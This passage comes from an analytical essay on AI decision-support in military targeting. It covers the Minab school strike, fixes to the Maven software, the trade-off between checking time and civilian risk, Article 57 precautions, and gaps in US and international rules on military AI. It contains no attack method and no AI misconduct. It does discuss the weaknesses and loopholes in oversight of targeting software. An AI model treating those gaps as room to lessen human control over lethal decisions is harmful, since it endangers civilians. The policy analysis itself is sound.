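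Hudson proposes a stop rule, under which grave civilian harm would trigger a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting. Pausing a whole campaign would give the enemy time to move weapons and repair air defences, so few commanders would accept it. A narrower pause would disrupt operations much less. After Minab, for example, Central Command could have suspended strikes only on fixed sites whose newest evidence was more than a year old.

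### Central Command's repairs to Maven

The public account of the changes Central Command made after the strike comes from Bloomberg, whose reporting The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* summarised on 22 September. The command worked with Palantir and the office that runs Maven to alter the software in dozens of ways. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts determine whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military also added more open-source information and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

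These changes address the right failure, because public sources already showed a school at Minab and rechecking the target before the strike was the best chance to notice it.

How well the AI check works depends on the data it uses. If one program catches 70 of 100 wrong records by examining satellite images, 30 remain. Adding a second program that also catches 70 percent would reduce that to nine if the two programs' misses are unrelated, but would leave all 30 if both have the same weakness or use the same outdated images. A check that used only the official database would have confirmed the Minab building as military because the database listed it that way. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes the broader argument that AI can amplify an institution's existing failures as well as add its own.

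Maven still can't correct the official databases, so an alert may end up like the analyst's note about the school, accurate but separate from the record that other planners use. Staff should be more likely to see the alert than the note, because it appears in the program where they plan strikes. But until someone corrects the database, planners who don't use Maven will see the old label.

The summary gives no figures for how many targets the new checks have flagged or how many the military has removed. Central Command could test the checks by running the revised system on the target list as it stood on 27 February, using only information available that day. The test should measure whether the system finds other wrong records that investigators have identified separately, and how many correct targets it flags. Finding the school would prove little, since the developers knew about it.

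### When delay costs lives

Soldiers raise the serious objection that checks take time, which the enemy can use to kill people. Critics of the 2022 civilian-harm plan said that the military already built the laws of war into its planning and that more review hampered it on the battlefield, according to Newswav's copy of Allam's article. Faster systems may also improve decisions. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) mostly raises concerns about the technology, but acknowledges that it could give commanders a clearer picture and help them share information as events unfold.

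The objection is right about some targets. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that an apparent rocket launcher is a lorry with two civilians in it, and a ten-minute check would catch 80 percent of such mistakes. The check would save 0.08 civilian lives on average. If waiting ten minutes carries a 10 percent chance that the launcher fires and kills ten people, the delay would lead to one death on average, and the commander should strike.

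Now suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a supposed arms factory is a school with 20 people inside. A two-hour check that catches 80 percent of mistakes would save 0.8 lives on average, and two more hours of production at a real factory are unlikely to cause nearly as many deaths. These numbers are invented, and a commander may give extra weight to his own soldiers' lives. Even so, the two cases differ enough that a single time limit for all targets would be a bad rule.

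Another argument commanders can make, that checking thousands of buildings prolongs a war and so kills more people, depends on faster bombing reliably ending wars. The United States hit about 13,000 targets in Iran in little more than a month, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in the region nearly nine months after the war began. Feldstein told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". One war can't show that slower bombing would have worked better, but this one makes the claim that faster bombing saves lives less certain.

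Adding reviewers would ease much of the conflict between speed and care. Reviewers cost money, but they can do most of their work on fixed targets before a war begins.

### The duty to take precautions

International law already covers the use of decision-support systems by regulating the people who use them. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. The United States and Israel never joined the protocol, but customary law contains parallel rules. *Principle of precautions*, a page from the NATO-affiliated cyber-defence centre CCDCOE, lists these rules alongside Article 57.

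The international law blog Völkerrechtsblog argues that an army using AI in targeting must also take precautions to ensure that the system is accurate and reliable. This seems a fair reading of the duty, because an officer who relies on software to identify a building can hardly claim to have verified it without knowing how often the software is wrong in that kind of place. If courts and military lawyers accepted the argument, separate precision figures for each place would almost become a legal requirement.

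Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that the duty also applies to speed, so a force that chooses a method that leaves no time to verify targets cannot use the lack of time as an excuse.

Article 57's weakness is that it sets no minimum for precision, review time or number of sources. Officers have to decide under pressure what is feasible, and any court that disagrees will usually do so years later, if it ever sees the evidence.

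### Rules written for military AI

The newer rules and statements differ in whether they bind anyone and in whether they cover software that only recommends targets.

| Rule or statement | Does it bind anyone? | Does it reach decision-support systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 57 of Additional Protocol I | Yes, the states that joined it; parallel customary rules bind the others | Yes, through the people who plan and decide on attacks |
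| US Directive 3000.09 | Yes, the US military, though the Pentagon can rewrite it | Only where the software is part of a weapon system |
| Senate committee's draft defence bill | Only if Congress passes it | Yes, in part |
| 2023 Political Declaration | No | Yes |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Not yet | Probably not |
| UN General Assembly resolution 80/58 | No, it arranges discussions | Yes |
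| US and Chinese statements of November 2026 | No | Perhaps, but too vaguely to change their use |

The Pentagon's main rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. Its requirements would suit Maven well. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, commanders and operators must have adequate training in what a system can and can't do, and its display must be "readily understandable to trained operators". The directive also covers software that points out targets to an operator if that software is part of a weapon, but it probably doesn't cover a target list that an analyst sees weeks before anyone chooses a weapon.

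The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons has other gaps. It doesn't apply to the CIA, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, although the agency has used armed drones. The deputy defence secretary can also waive most of the senior-level review of autonomous weapons for urgent military need. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that, as of 2019, no weapon had been required to go through that review.

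On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should treat the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right. That would close the gap for Maven, but it could bring in so much ordinary software that officials would routinely grant waivers.

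Congress has considered going further. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection, let operators intervene, and provide enough information for monitoring. It would also create a repository for failures and near misses, and forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the same text urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The draft assigns their testing to an office whose funding the Pentagon's budget request would cut by two-thirds. It had not become law by early December.

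International rules are further from having an effect. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, explicitly includes decision-support systems and asks states to train staff against automation bias, but it is voluntary. In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, with two years to write a text, but left open whether the rules would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. The rules will probably not cover a system like Lavender, whose recommendations a person approves, because the talks concern weapons that attack without further human action.

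Resolution 80/58 led to informal discussions in Geneva in June 2026 about military AI more broadly. Human Rights Watch used them to call for an immediate moratorium on AI as a basis for targeting decisions, until states can guarantee conditions such as meaningful human control and systems whose workings people can trace. A moratorium would prevent errors caused by the software, but not those caused by old records. It could also stop states from using AI to detect that a target is a school, depending on how they interpreted it. States that now see military AI as essential are unlikely to agree to a moratorium.

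The United States and China made their statements after President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November. China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement from the talks included this. Even a written agreement would demand very little, because an officer who spent 20 seconds confirming that a target was a man would count as involved.
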